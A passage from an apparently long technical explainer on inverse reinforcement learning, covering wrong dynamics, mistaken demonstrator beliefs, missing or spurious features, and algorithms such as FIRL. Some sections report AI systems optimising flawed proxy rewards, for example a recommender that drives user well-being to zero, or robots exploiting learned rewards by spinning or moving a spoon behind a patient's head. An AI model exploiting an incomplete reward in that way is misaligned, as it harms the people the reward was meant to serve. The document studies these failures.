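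Both rewards predict her trips perfectly as long as the observer keeps the same wrong dynamics, but they can mislead an agent that plans under the right dynamics. Suppose a handrail cuts the slip probability to 0.05. With a penalty of 30, the agent calculates an expected loss of 1.5 on the short path, so it takes the detour. The true expected loss on the short path is 0.5, so the detour leaves the agent 0.5 worse off per trip. If the recovered reward instead makes the detour enjoyable, the agent takes it even after someone has filled in the pit, and is 1 worse off per trip.

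Small errors do little harm here: an observer who assumes a slip probability of 0.29 recovers a penalty of 10.3. But this observer had only one number to infer. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard demonstrator model tolerates wrong dynamics when any outcome can have any reward. Suppose we subtract 300 from the hiker's reward for crossing safely and add 700 to her reward for falling in. At a slip probability of 0.3 the changes cancel, as in next-state redistribution, and she behaves as before. At 0.31 they raise the value of the short path by 10, which makes it the better choice. An observer who assumes 0.31 recovers the same reward whether or not the hiker's reward was changed, and it can't be close to both true rewards. As with the discount factor, the example needs huge rewards that almost cancel.

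Observers often have to estimate probabilities from the demonstrations, which include few risky actions if the demonstrator is careful. In 100 trips the hiker tries the short path about 12 times, and she could plausibly fall in two times or five. Two falls would lead the observer to estimate a slip probability of 0.17 and a penalty of 18, while five would lead to estimates of 0.42 and 7.2.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore use the demonstrator's choices as further evidence about the dynamics. Their method looks for the reward $R$, the believed dynamics $\tau_B$ and the true dynamics $\tau$ that maximise

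$$\sum_t \Bigl[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;\,R,\tau_B) + \log\tau(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Bigr].$$

The demonstrator's choices depend on the reward and on its beliefs about the dynamics, while the outcomes depend on the true dynamics. If the method assumes that these beliefs are true, the choices also provide information about transitions that the demonstrator rarely or never made.

This can't help with a single pit, because any change in $p$ can be offset by a change in $D$. It can help when a few parameters have to fit choices all over a map. Herman and colleagues tested it on a grid made from a satellite image, where a simulated agent walked to a goal. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in forest, so the agent had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the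 goal, while the dynamics had 45 parameters.

To predict the agent well, joint estimation needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy IRL with separately estimated dynamics. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately. Its advantage persisted when Herman and colleagues moved the estimated reward and dynamics to a second satellite image. They scored the predicted behaviour and the dynamics but did not compare the recovered rewards with the true one. They also set the agent's beliefs equal to the true dynamics, so the experiment did not test whether the method can tell the two apart.

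More recent work has looked for bounds on the damage. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier result to several agents. For any reward $r$ that fits the demonstrations under the true dynamics $\tau$, some reward $\hat r$ that fits them under the estimated dynamics $\hat\tau$ satisfies

$$|r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)| \le \gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl|V(s')\bigl(\tau(s'\mid s,a)-\hat\tau(s'\mid s,a)\bigr)\bigr|,$$

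provided that the estimated policy includes no action the demonstrators never take. An error in the odds therefore matters in proportion to the value of the states it concerns. For the observer who assumes 0.1 instead of 0.3, and without discounting, the right-hand side is $10\times 0.2 = 2$. A reward that close does exist: it keeps the penalty at 10 and adds a charge of 2 for setting out on the short path. But the observer who adjusts only the penalty gets 30, which is wrong by 20. The bound applies to the nearest reward that fits, and an algorithm may return a different one.

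*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the related problem of learning a reward from people's preferences when part of the state is hidden. One step of its proof shows that, after one observation, a wrong model distorts the estimate of the hidden state by an expected amount at most proportional to the model's error.

### A hiker with the wrong odds

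An observer can also measure the dynamics perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. Rawat and Rust define the problem, in both economics and IRL, as one in which people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do. The model of the demonstrator should therefore use the probabilities she believes, even where they differ from the true ones.

Suppose the hiker thinks she slips only 10 per cent of the time. The short path then seems to cost her 1, the same as the detour, so she takes each on half her trips. An observer who uses the true probability of 0.3 solves $0.3D - 1 = 0$ and recovers a penalty of about 3.3. If a handrail cuts the slip probability to 0.2, an agent with this penalty takes the short path at an apparent cost of 0.67. The real cost is 2, so the agent loses 1 per trip compared with the detour. Hong and colleagues' loose bound for the illusion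 of control covers this bias.

Her choices alone can't show whether she has false beliefs. If she takes the detour on 88 per cent of trips, she may believe the slip probability is 0.3 and have a penalty of 10, but 0.1 and 30 or 0.6 and 5 would fit equally well. Recording her falls reveals only the true slip probability. Making the detour longer changes $c$ but doesn't help the observer split the product $pD$.

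The problem also arises outside the pit example. For a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, Cao and colleagues' formula, given earlier, turns a policy and any dynamics into a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. So if the reward can be any function of the state and action, every belief about the dynamics has a reward that fits. Restricting the reward to a few features rules out some beliefs. For example, an observer who knows that the detour lowers the reward by 1 can rule out that the hiker believes she never slips.

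Observing the hiker at several slip probabilities can reveal an error in the model if her beliefs don't change with them. If she always believes the probability is 0.1, she is always indifferent, so an observer who uses the true probabilities recovers a penalty of 3.3 where the slip probability is 0.3, 10 where it is 0.1, and 20 where it is 0.05. These estimates disagree, so something in the model must be wrong. But if she always underestimates the probability threefold, the observer recovers 3.3 everywhere and has no sign of the error.

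This second hiker behaves exactly like someone with accurate beliefs and a milder dislike of pits. Villin and colleagues' bound for imperfect demonstrators helps little here, because it guarantees only that the learned reward will transfer about as well as she does, and she walks into danger wherever she goes.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

The observer can separate beliefs from rewards by watching the demonstrator in a task where the reward is already known. Suppose someone covers the pit with a net and charges the hiker a fine of 20 for each fall. She takes the detour on 73 per cent of trips, which gives log-odds of 1. The observer solves $20p - 1 = 1$ and learns that she believes the probability of slipping is 0.1. At the open pit she takes the detour half of the time, and with $p = 0.1$ the observer recovers the correct penalty of 10. This assumes the net has not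 changed her estimate of the probability of slipping.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm. It fits one set of believed dynamics, shared by all the training tasks, and a separate table or neural network of soft Q-values for each task. The Q-values have to make the recorded actions likely and satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which links them to the known rewards and the believed dynamics. The algorithm uses only the recorded states and actions. It ignores the outcomes because they don't show what the demonstrator expected to happen. Ordinary IRL with the learned beliefs then recovers the reward in new tasks.

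Even with a known reward, a single training task may not be enough to infer what the demonstrator believes her actions do. If she always aims for one target, the algorithm can explain anything she does by assuming she thinks every action leads straight there. More tasks with different targets rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcomes to those that some real action could produce. This usually helped when the demonstrator had the same misconception everywhere, but it had mixed effects when the misconception varied from place to place.

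One experiment tested reward learning on a 7 by 7 grid with a simulated user who had confused the four direction buttons and might, for example, press "left" and move down. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed under the assumption that the user knew what the buttons did. When it used the learned estimate of the user's beliefs about the buttons instead, it recovered rewards that led to good policies. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method, which learned the rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

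Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with a known reward and nine possible landing sites. The algorithm found that their play fit a slower game better than the real one, as if they underestimated gravity. Software used this model of the slower game to infer what each player was trying to do, then chose the action that would achieve it in the real game. The players landed significantly more often with this help. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

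The study is good evidence that people act as if the dynamics were different, but it did not infer any rewards from human play. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too hard to think through. The correction to the reward would be the same in either case for the task they were playing, but people who know the real dynamics might plan differently if the task became easier.

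### A model that treats luck as choice

Even if the hiker and the observer agree on the correct odds, the observer may recover the wrong reward, because some demonstrator models handle chance badly. The best-known case is the original maximum entropy model. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced it two years before the causal version. In a deterministic environment, the original model gives each path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Paths with equal rewards are then equally likely, which is sensible when the agent controls the whole path.

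For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues imagined drawing the outcome of every action in advance and applying the deterministic rule to each draw. This amounts to a hiker who knows before she sets out whether she would slip. With a penalty of 10, she takes the detour almost always when she would slip and 27 per cent of the time when she wouldn't, or 49 per cent overall. Averaging over all the draws is usually too expensive, so they also assumed that randomness in the transitions "has a limited effect on behavior". The resulting approximation scores an action by the logarithm of its expected exponential reward. For the short path, this is

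$$\log\left(0.7\,e^{0} + 0.3\,e^{-D}\right) \ge \log 0.7 = -0.36.$$

However bad the pit is, it can lower the short path's score by at most 0.36. The detour scores −1, so the model predicts that the hiker will take it on at most 34 per cent of trips.

Gleave and Toyer explain the error as the assumption that the agent can choose the outcome it wants by incurring a "log cost", which here is 0.36 for a safe crossing. The model can therefore assign the highest probability to a path that depends on a very unlikely event if the path's reward is high enough, although no real policy could make the event any more likely.

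*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) later derived the same model without the approximation and showed that it stays as close as possible to the real dynamics while matching the demonstrated feature counts. But the model may still depart from those dynamics. With a penalty of 10, a hiker on the short path falls about once in 50,000 attempts under the model, compared with three in ten in reality.

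An observer who fits this model to the hiker's trips and lets both costs vary will infer a penalty of 0 for falling in and a detour cost of −2, because the hiker falls in on 30 per cent of her attempts at the short path and, according to the model, someone who minded falling in would have done so less often. This observer knows the correct odds of slipping but infers the same reward as the observer who ignored slipping. If the observer fixes the detour's cost at 1, the best-fitting penalty is about 2, and the model predicts the detour on 33 per cent of trips, although the hiker takes it on 88 per cent.

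Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published algorithms only approximate the feature counts that the model requires. The 2008 algorithm uses the optimistic scores to calculate the hiker's choices, then uses the real odds to calculate how often she falls. With the penalty for the detour fixed at 1, it would keep raising the penalty for falling without limit, because even an infinite penalty leaves her on the short path 66 per cent of the time. In their experiments, an exact algorithm learned better rewards, but it does not remove the model's optimism.

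In 2010 Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected the model by requiring each action to depend only on what the agent has already seen. Future states can't influence earlier actions. The change is easiest to see in how the two models score an action, where $Z(s')$ is the exponential of the next state's score:

$$\text{2008:}\quad \log Z(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log\sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,Z(s'),$$

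$$\text{2010:}\quad \log Z(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\log Z(s').$$

The older model takes the logarithm of an average, and the newer one takes the average of the logarithms. The first is never smaller than the second, so any error the older model makes is towards optimism. The two agree when nothing is random. In the newer model the short path scores $0.7\times 0 + 0.3\times(-10) = -3$, which leads to the correct 88 per cent. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the correction as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from randomness in the environment. Without this correction, the model can learn to seek out unpredictable places.

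The flaw did not affect the original application, which predicted the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, because Ziebart and colleagues modelled the road network as deterministic. It still matters for later methods that build on the 2008 model. Gleave and Toyer note that guided cost learning, which samples paths so that it doesn't need known dynamics, is theoretically sound only in deterministic environments. Relative entropy IRL also builds on the 2008 model, and Herman and colleagues suspect that this is why it did worse than maximum causal entropy IRL in their forest experiment.

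### An apprentice with different dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat chance outcomes as choices when the apprentice's body or equipment differs from the demonstrator's. Suppose the short path is the only route, and the hiker falls into the pit on 30 per cent of trips. A sure-footed robot that has to visit each state as often as the hiker does would need to jump into the pit deliberately on 30 per cent of its trips.

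Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied apprentices of this kind, which see how often the expert visits each state but don't know the expert's dynamics. They compared the policy an apprentice learns from such demonstrations with the policy it would have learned from an expert who shared its own dynamics. The difference in true value is at most

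$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,d(\tau^L,\tau^E).$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward in any state. The distance $d$ between the apprentice's dynamics $\tau^L$ and the expert's $\tau^E$ is the total absolute difference in their next-state probabilities, for the state and action where that total is largest. For slip probabilities of 0 and 0.3, $d$ is 0.6.

Viano and colleagues' own example resembles the robot's situation. One action leads to a good state unless the agent slips, and the other always leads to a bad state. The agent then stays in whichever state it reaches for ever, receiving 1 per step in the good state or −1 in the bad one. If the expert slips 30 per cent of the time, the apprentice never slips, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the apprentice earns 3.6 instead of 9, a loss of 5.4 where the bound allows 54. The loss in this example grows in proportion to the mismatch but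 is only $1-\gamma$ times the bound, which they call tight. The opposite mismatch can leave the apprentice with no solution. If only the apprentice slips, no policy lets it reach the good state as often as the expert does.

The remedy is to train the apprentice against an imaginary opponent that takes over a fixed share of its moves and always picks the worst action. In the example, an opponent that controls 30 per cent of the moves accounts for all the expert's falls. The apprentice then learns to choose the good action every time, and the loss disappears. In general, the method has a looser bound than ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, because the opponent can also make the apprentice too cautious.

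Viano and colleagues tested both methods on four grids and on a fifth environment with a non-linear reward. Noise sent the expert to a random square on up to 20 per cent of moves, and the apprentice on up to 10 per cent. The ordinary method performed worse as the mismatch grew, while the robust method performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true reward. When the expert had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

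The main comparison used whichever of four opponent strengths worked best, so anyone who must choose the strength in advance should expect a smaller gain. If a rough estimate of the expert's dynamics is available, Viano and colleagues suggest giving the opponent a share equal to half the estimated distance between the expert's dynamics and the learner's. For slip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, that share is 20 per cent.

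The method protects the apprentice's performance but doesn't establish what the expert values. Viano and colleagues also considered fitting a reward in another environment and then transferring it to the apprentice's. But different environments could give different rewards that match the same demonstrations, and a modeller who doesn't know the expert's dynamics can't tell which reward reflects the expert's intentions.

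## Features that the model leaves out

A driver likes speed and dislikes fines. At each moment she chooses between driving fast and driving slowly. Driving slowly is worth 0, and driving fast is worth +1 when no police are near and −2 when they are. Her choice doesn't affect where the police will be next. She is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$, so she drives fast 73 per cent of the time without police and 12 per cent of the time with them. An observer has unlimited data, the right demonstrator model and the right dynamics, but records only her speed.

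The observer's reward has one weight, $w$, for driving fast, and the best fit is the weight that reproduces how often she drives fast overall. If police are near half the time, she drives fast 42.5 per cent of the time, which gives

$$w = \log\frac{0.425}{0.575} = -0.30.$$

The recovered reward implies that she dislikes speed. An agent that optimises it never drives fast and earns 0 per choice. Driving fast whenever the police are away would earn 0.5, and even the driver earns 0.25 despite her mistakes.

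The same driver goes fast 61 per cent of the time on roads where police are near only a fifth of the time, and the observer recovers a weight of +0.44. An agent with this reward always drives fast. It earns 0.4 per choice on those roads, half of what is possible, and would lose 0.5 per choice on the roads with more police. The driver's preferences are the same in both places, but the sign of the recovered weight depends on how common police were where the observer collected the data.

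This may not matter to an agent that can't see the police either, because the recovered weight has the same sign as the average value of fast driving on each set of roads (−0.5 on the first and +0.4 on the second). But if police are near 35 per cent of the time, fast driving is worth −0.05 on average, yet the observer recovers a weight of +0.07. The driver already avoids speeding near police most of the time, so the observer underestimates how much she dislikes it. Doubling the penalty would only lower her rate of fast driving near police from 12 to 2 per cent.

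### A missing combination

The obvious repair is to install a police detector and add "police near" to the reward as a separate term:

$$R = w_1\,(\text{fast}) + w_2\,(\text{police near}).$$

The observer still recovers −0.30 for speed. "Police near" has the same value whether she drives fast or slowly, so $w_2$ adds the same amount to both options, cancels out of her choice probabilities, and could be any number. The term would affect her choices if she could pick a route with fewer police, but it would then represent a dislike of police, not of speeding past them.

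The observer can recover the correct weights by adding the feature "fast and police near", which equals 1 only when both are true. The driver's log-odds of driving fast are 1 when no police are near and −2 when they are, so the observer recovers a weight of 1 for "fast" and −3 for the combination.

A missing feature and a missing interaction can therefore have the same effect. An observer with no detector recovers the same weight for speed, and predicts the same behaviour, as one with a detector but no combined feature. The first observer needs a new measurement, while the second already has the data and needs only a formula that combines its features. Some algorithms can build such a formula from the given features, as the next section describes.

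### What matching the features guarantees

An apprentice with the same feature counts as the demonstrator earns the same true reward, as noted earlier, provided that the reward is linear in those features. Abbeel and Ng proved that matching the counts approximately is nearly as good. Let $\mu(\pi)$ be the list of expected feature counts under a policy $\pi$, and suppose that the apprentice's policy $\pi_L$ comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$. For any weights $w$ of length at most 1,

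$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi_L) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \le \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\mu(\pi_L)-\mu(\pi_E)\rVert \le \epsilon.$$

Their algorithm starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every listed policy by the widest margin, adds the best policy for those weights to the list, and repeats until the margin is at most $\epsilon$. A suitable random mixture of the listed policies then comes within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's feature counts, even if the algorithm hasn't found the true weights. The number of demonstrations that suffices depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

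The guarantee fails if the true reward depends on a feature that isn't on the model's list. An apprentice whose features leave out the police matches the driver's count of fast choices by driving fast 42.5 per cent of the time, whether or not police are present. It earns −0.21 per choice, while the driver earns 0.25.

Adding only a police detector can make matters worse. If the apprentice counts fast driving and police encounters separately, it can match both of the expert's counts exactly by driving fast 85 per cent of the time near police and never anywhere else, which earns a reward of −0.85.

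Abbeel and Ng also cover rewards that are only roughly linear in the features. If the best linear reward is off by at most some amount in every state, the apprentice's shortfall is at most a constant multiple of that amount. This is reassuring when the error is small, but in the police example it is large. The best single weight for speed is −0.5, which is off by 1.5 whether or not police are present, and driving fast on an empty road is worth less than that.

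### How much a missing feature can cost

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, put a number on the danger. Suppose that the true reward is $w^*\cdot\phi$, with $w^*$ scaled to length 1, and that the learner sees only $A\phi$, where the matrix $A$ might, for example, pick out some of the features. Two policies look identical to the learner if $A$ turns the difference between their feature counts into zero. The teaching risk is the most true reward that such an invisible difference can carry, per unit of length:

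$$\rho(A;w^*) = \max_{Av=0,\ \lVert v\rVert\le 1} w^*\cdot v.$$

It is 0 when the learner sees everything that matters and 1 when it sees nothing that does. If the learner matches the demonstrator in every feature it sees, the difference in their true performance satisfies

$$|w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi_L))| \le \rho(A;w^*)\,\lVert\mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi_L)\rVert.$$

The police example has three candidate features: "fast", "police near" and "fast and police near". Their true weights are 1, 0 and −3, which we divide by $\sqrt{10}$ to get length 1. A learner that sees only "fast" has a teaching risk of $3/\sqrt{10} = 0.95$. Adding "police near" leaves the risk at 0.95, but adding "fast and police near" lowers it to 0. The bound is exact for the apprentice that drives fast 42.5 per cent of the time everywhere. In the original units, it gives a gap of 0.46, the difference between 0.25 and −0.21.

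In Haug and colleagues' method, the teacher reveals to the learner, at each step, the feature that most lowers the teaching risk. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, so the method suits a teacher who knows the reward, not an observer trying to recover it.

Optimal demonstrations don't make up for a missing feature, and suboptimal ones can be better for the learner. In an example by Haug and colleagues, five cells in a row carry rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal teacher walks to the right-hand end and steps back and forth between the two best cells. But a policy that does the same at the left-hand end visits the middle cell just as often, so the learner may choose the two worst cells. A teacher who goes to the middle and alternates between the third and fourth cells collects less reward but limits how badly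 the learner can do, because the mirror image of that policy alternates between the third and second cells.

A missing feature can also make a competent demonstrator look irrational. Suppose a perfect driver goes fast whenever the police are away, which is half the time. No nonzero weight on speed makes that behavior optimal, so an observer who can't see the police will conclude that she often makes mistakes. Haug and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any teaching risk above 0, under a technical assumption about the set of achievable feature counts.

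### Optimising an incomplete reward

The losses so far have been bounded because the driver's reward is bounded. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when optimising an incomplete reward does unlimited harm. In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. An agent receives a proxy reward that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. The agent gains by cutting an ignored attribute whenever this frees resources, so if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum.

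Leaving features out of the reward need not be disastrous. The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The person values their sum, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises those two to 7.1 each and lets the others fall to 0, for a total of 14.1. It doesn't push the others below 0, because that would free no more resources.

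Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the harm has no limit under two conditions:

- For any level of value, the possible states that reach it form a bounded, closed set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- An ignored attribute can fall far enough.

However bad an outcome we name, the agent will then eventually do at least that much harm if the ignored attribute's minimum value is low enough. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out and every method of optimising it. Diminishing returns make the first condition more likely to hold. It holds, for example, if the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, provided that value and resource use each add up across attributes and the resources needed for a further unit of an attribute never become negligible.

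One remedy is to stop the agent from changing the ignored attributes, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody has listed. Another remedy is for the person to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this guarantees improvement if those attributes matter strictly more than the rest and the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up.

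Including every attribute in the proxy is not sufficient either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth that the earlier model covers only proxies that drop attributes, when a proxy can also depend on all of them in too simple a way. The paper therefore studies proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off wrongly. If the attributes are bounded, any outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling scores highest under some such proxy. A restaurant's agent whose proxy rewards both meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

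Cross and colleagues prove that harmful proxies exist, but not that learning is likely to produce one. Demonstrations carry evidence about trade-offs, so IRL with the right features has some protection that their model leaves out.

### Features that only look relevant

Adding every feature that might matter brings the opposite problem, because some features don't matter but usually accompany ones that do. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using rewards learned from preferences between pairs of recorded runs. The probability of preferring a run is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, much as in the Boltzmann-rational model. For each of three simulated robots, they generated 52,326 preferences from a known true reward, fitted a neural network to those preferences, and trained a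 new policy on the learned reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward rated the failing policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward, not policy training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the recorded runs, and the robot reached speeds far beyond any in the data by spinning. Removing the irrelevant joint angles and speeds from the input drastically improved its performance.

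Nearly all of the feeding robot's recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the signed distance from spoon to mouth predicted the preferences about as well as the absolute distance. The learned reward used the signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant features didn't help here, because the distance to the mouth was a relevant feature that the network misused.

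In another feeding test, Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's input, and success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without the same information in its input. Learning the reward can therefore require a feature that the robot doesn't need in order to act well.

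Scratching, like the driver's missing combination, depends on several conditions at once. The robot has to touch the right spot, move far enough from the last point of contact, and not press too hard. The network's inputs contained all the information needed to learn this, but the robot still could not scratch with more data, a larger network or irrelevant features removed. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a ready-made feature for whether the robot had scratched.

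These failures were hard to detect from accuracy. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. By EPIC distance, the rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned without noise when measured on states from the training data, but further from it when measured on the states that the new policies visited.

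The data were simulated preferences rather than demonstrations, but IRL has the same difficulty. If two features always occur together in the data, fitting a reward to that data cannot show which of them matters.

Later work has found the same problem in reward models for language. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) used an odd-one-out task with five kinds of food. Each training example had four items of one kind, say fruit, and one of another. A model trained only on examples with four fruits could succeed by learning to pick whatever wasn't fruit. Such models often did no better on other kinds of food than the 20 per cent expected by chance. A method that also trained on unlabelled examples from the new kind of food learned the intended rule.

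*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good. The training data then include pairs of answers that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs that differ only in other respects, which are labelled as ties. The method doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features, and it raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by up to 5.4 per cent.

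Even when the reward is correct, a policy can confuse features that occur together in training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always on the right during training. Agents could learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin.

### Asking people for the missing feature

A person can often say which feature mattered. In an example from *PREDILECT* (2024), someone who preferred one of two runs by a mobile robot explained that the robot didn't need to go so close to a group of people, a reason the preference alone would not have conveyed.

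Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use such reasons to choose between features that coincide. Suppose a person always prefers that a robot pick up a large red box and not a small blue one. A reward based on colour fits perfectly, but later favours a small red box over a large blue one. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", a language model turns this reason into a direction $\psi$ in the space where the reward model represents each run. The method then splits the representation $\phi$ of a run into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder:

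$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Training makes the first part explain the preference and discourages the remainder from doing so. Hwang and colleagues report that their method is up to 1.5 times as accurate as others when the old correlations no longer hold in the test data, and that its policies perform up to twice as well in new tasks.

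Reasons work if the reward model can already represent the right feature. If it can't, the person can teach the feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposed this idea, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), by the same researchers, developed it further. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature should fall steadily along this path, called a feature trace, so every pair of states on it is a comparison. In one experiment, the average trace had 31 states, which gives 465 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then uses corrections or demonstrations to learn how much weight to give it. The robot asks for a new feature when its existing ones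 explain a correction poorly. A later section covers diagnostic methods like this one.

With an expert teacher, four traces were enough for simple features such as the distance to the table. Bobu and colleagues then removed one relevant feature from the reward in each of three tasks and had the expert teach it. The resulting reward was closer to the true one than a reward from deep maximum entropy IRL, whatever the amount of data. (They rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, which removes differences of scale but not potential shaping.)

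The advantage held when twelve novices taught the missing feature with a mouse in a simulator, even though the other method had expert demonstrations on a real arm. The advantage was no longer reliable when the novices taught every feature in the reward. All twelve had technical backgrounds, and an expert still supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary user could do alone.

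Bobu and colleagues expect some features, such as slowing down near objects, to be harder to trace than distance. Slowing down near objects is an interaction, like driving fast near police. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) addresses such cases by learning how the situation changes a feature's importance. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. The person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects the feature, or that there is no difference. The robot uses these answers to learn a calibrated feature, which adjusts the original one to the situation.

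In principle, this could correct the driver's reward. A calibrated speed feature might equal 1 for driving fast without police, 2/3 for driving slowly, and 0 for driving fast near police. With a weight of 3, the rewards are 3, 2 and 0, each 2 higher than the true reward.

In simulations, every method began with a first stage of 100 or 300 questions. After that, the method needed a tenth as many preferences about the overall reward as the other methods to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15 per cent more accurate when only 5 to 10 such preferences were available. Twelve people who taught it their own preferences rated the calibrated features above the original ones, with little further improvement between 50 and 100 questions. For one feature, six of them had broadly similar preferences and the other six had five different ones, so a feature learned from one person may not suit another.

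Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that the method sometimes failed to learn that a feature was irrelevant, for instance when the stove was off, because randomly chosen questions missed important situations. The method also requires original features that people can understand.

Feature traces and calibrated features both build the new feature from what the robot already records, so neither can help an observer who has no police detector. Tien and colleagues call it an open challenge to learn a reward when some relevant features are unobservable.

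## Two ways to learn a reward that is not linear in its features

The driver's reward needs the combination "fast and police near", which is easy to add by hand when there are only two atomic features. The highway simulation that Choi and Kim used has 31 atomic features. A combination can require, forbid or ignore each one, so there are about 600 trillion possible combinations.

Some algorithms search for a short list of useful combinations of features, called composite features, and keep the reward linear in those. Others assume only that states with similar features have similar rewards.

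### FIRL: features from a regression tree

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) presented FIRL, an algorithm that alternates between optimising a reward and fitting features to it. The optimisation step finds a reward for every state that makes the demonstrations optimal and stays as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. The fitting step approximates this reward with a regression tree, which splits the states by one atomic feature at a time until the states in each group have similar rewards. Each final group, or leaf, becomes a composite feature for the next round. For the driver, the tree might split on "fast" and then split the fast states on "police near". Its leaves would be driving slowly (reward 0), driving fast without police (reward 1) and driving fast near police (reward −2).

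FIRL's tree uses only the atomic features that help it fit the reward. Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with a boosting method that does not select features this way. The boosting method builds new features by comparing only the demonstrated path with the current best one. Because of irrelevant features, it did little better than a purely linear method.

Each state belongs to exactly one leaf, so only one composite feature can be true at a time. If the driver also dislikes tailgating at any speed, the tree has to split all three leaves again, whereas a weighted sum would need only one more feature. FIRL also assumes that the demonstrator is optimal. If the driver once speeds past a police car in a lapse of attention, FIRL looks for a reward that makes this optimal, and it may add features only to single out that occasion.

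### BNP-FIRL: a prior over formulas

Choi and Kim's algorithm, BNP-FIRL (Bayesian nonparametric FIRL), allows for mistakes and for several composite features in the same state. "Nonparametric" here means that the modeller does not fix the number of composite features in advance. Each one is a conjunction of atomic features or their negations, such as "fast and not raining". With $M$ atomic features $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_M$ and $K$ composite ones, three arrays of zeros and ones describe the whole list:

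- $Z_{mk}$ is 1 if atomic feature $m$ appears in composite feature $k$.
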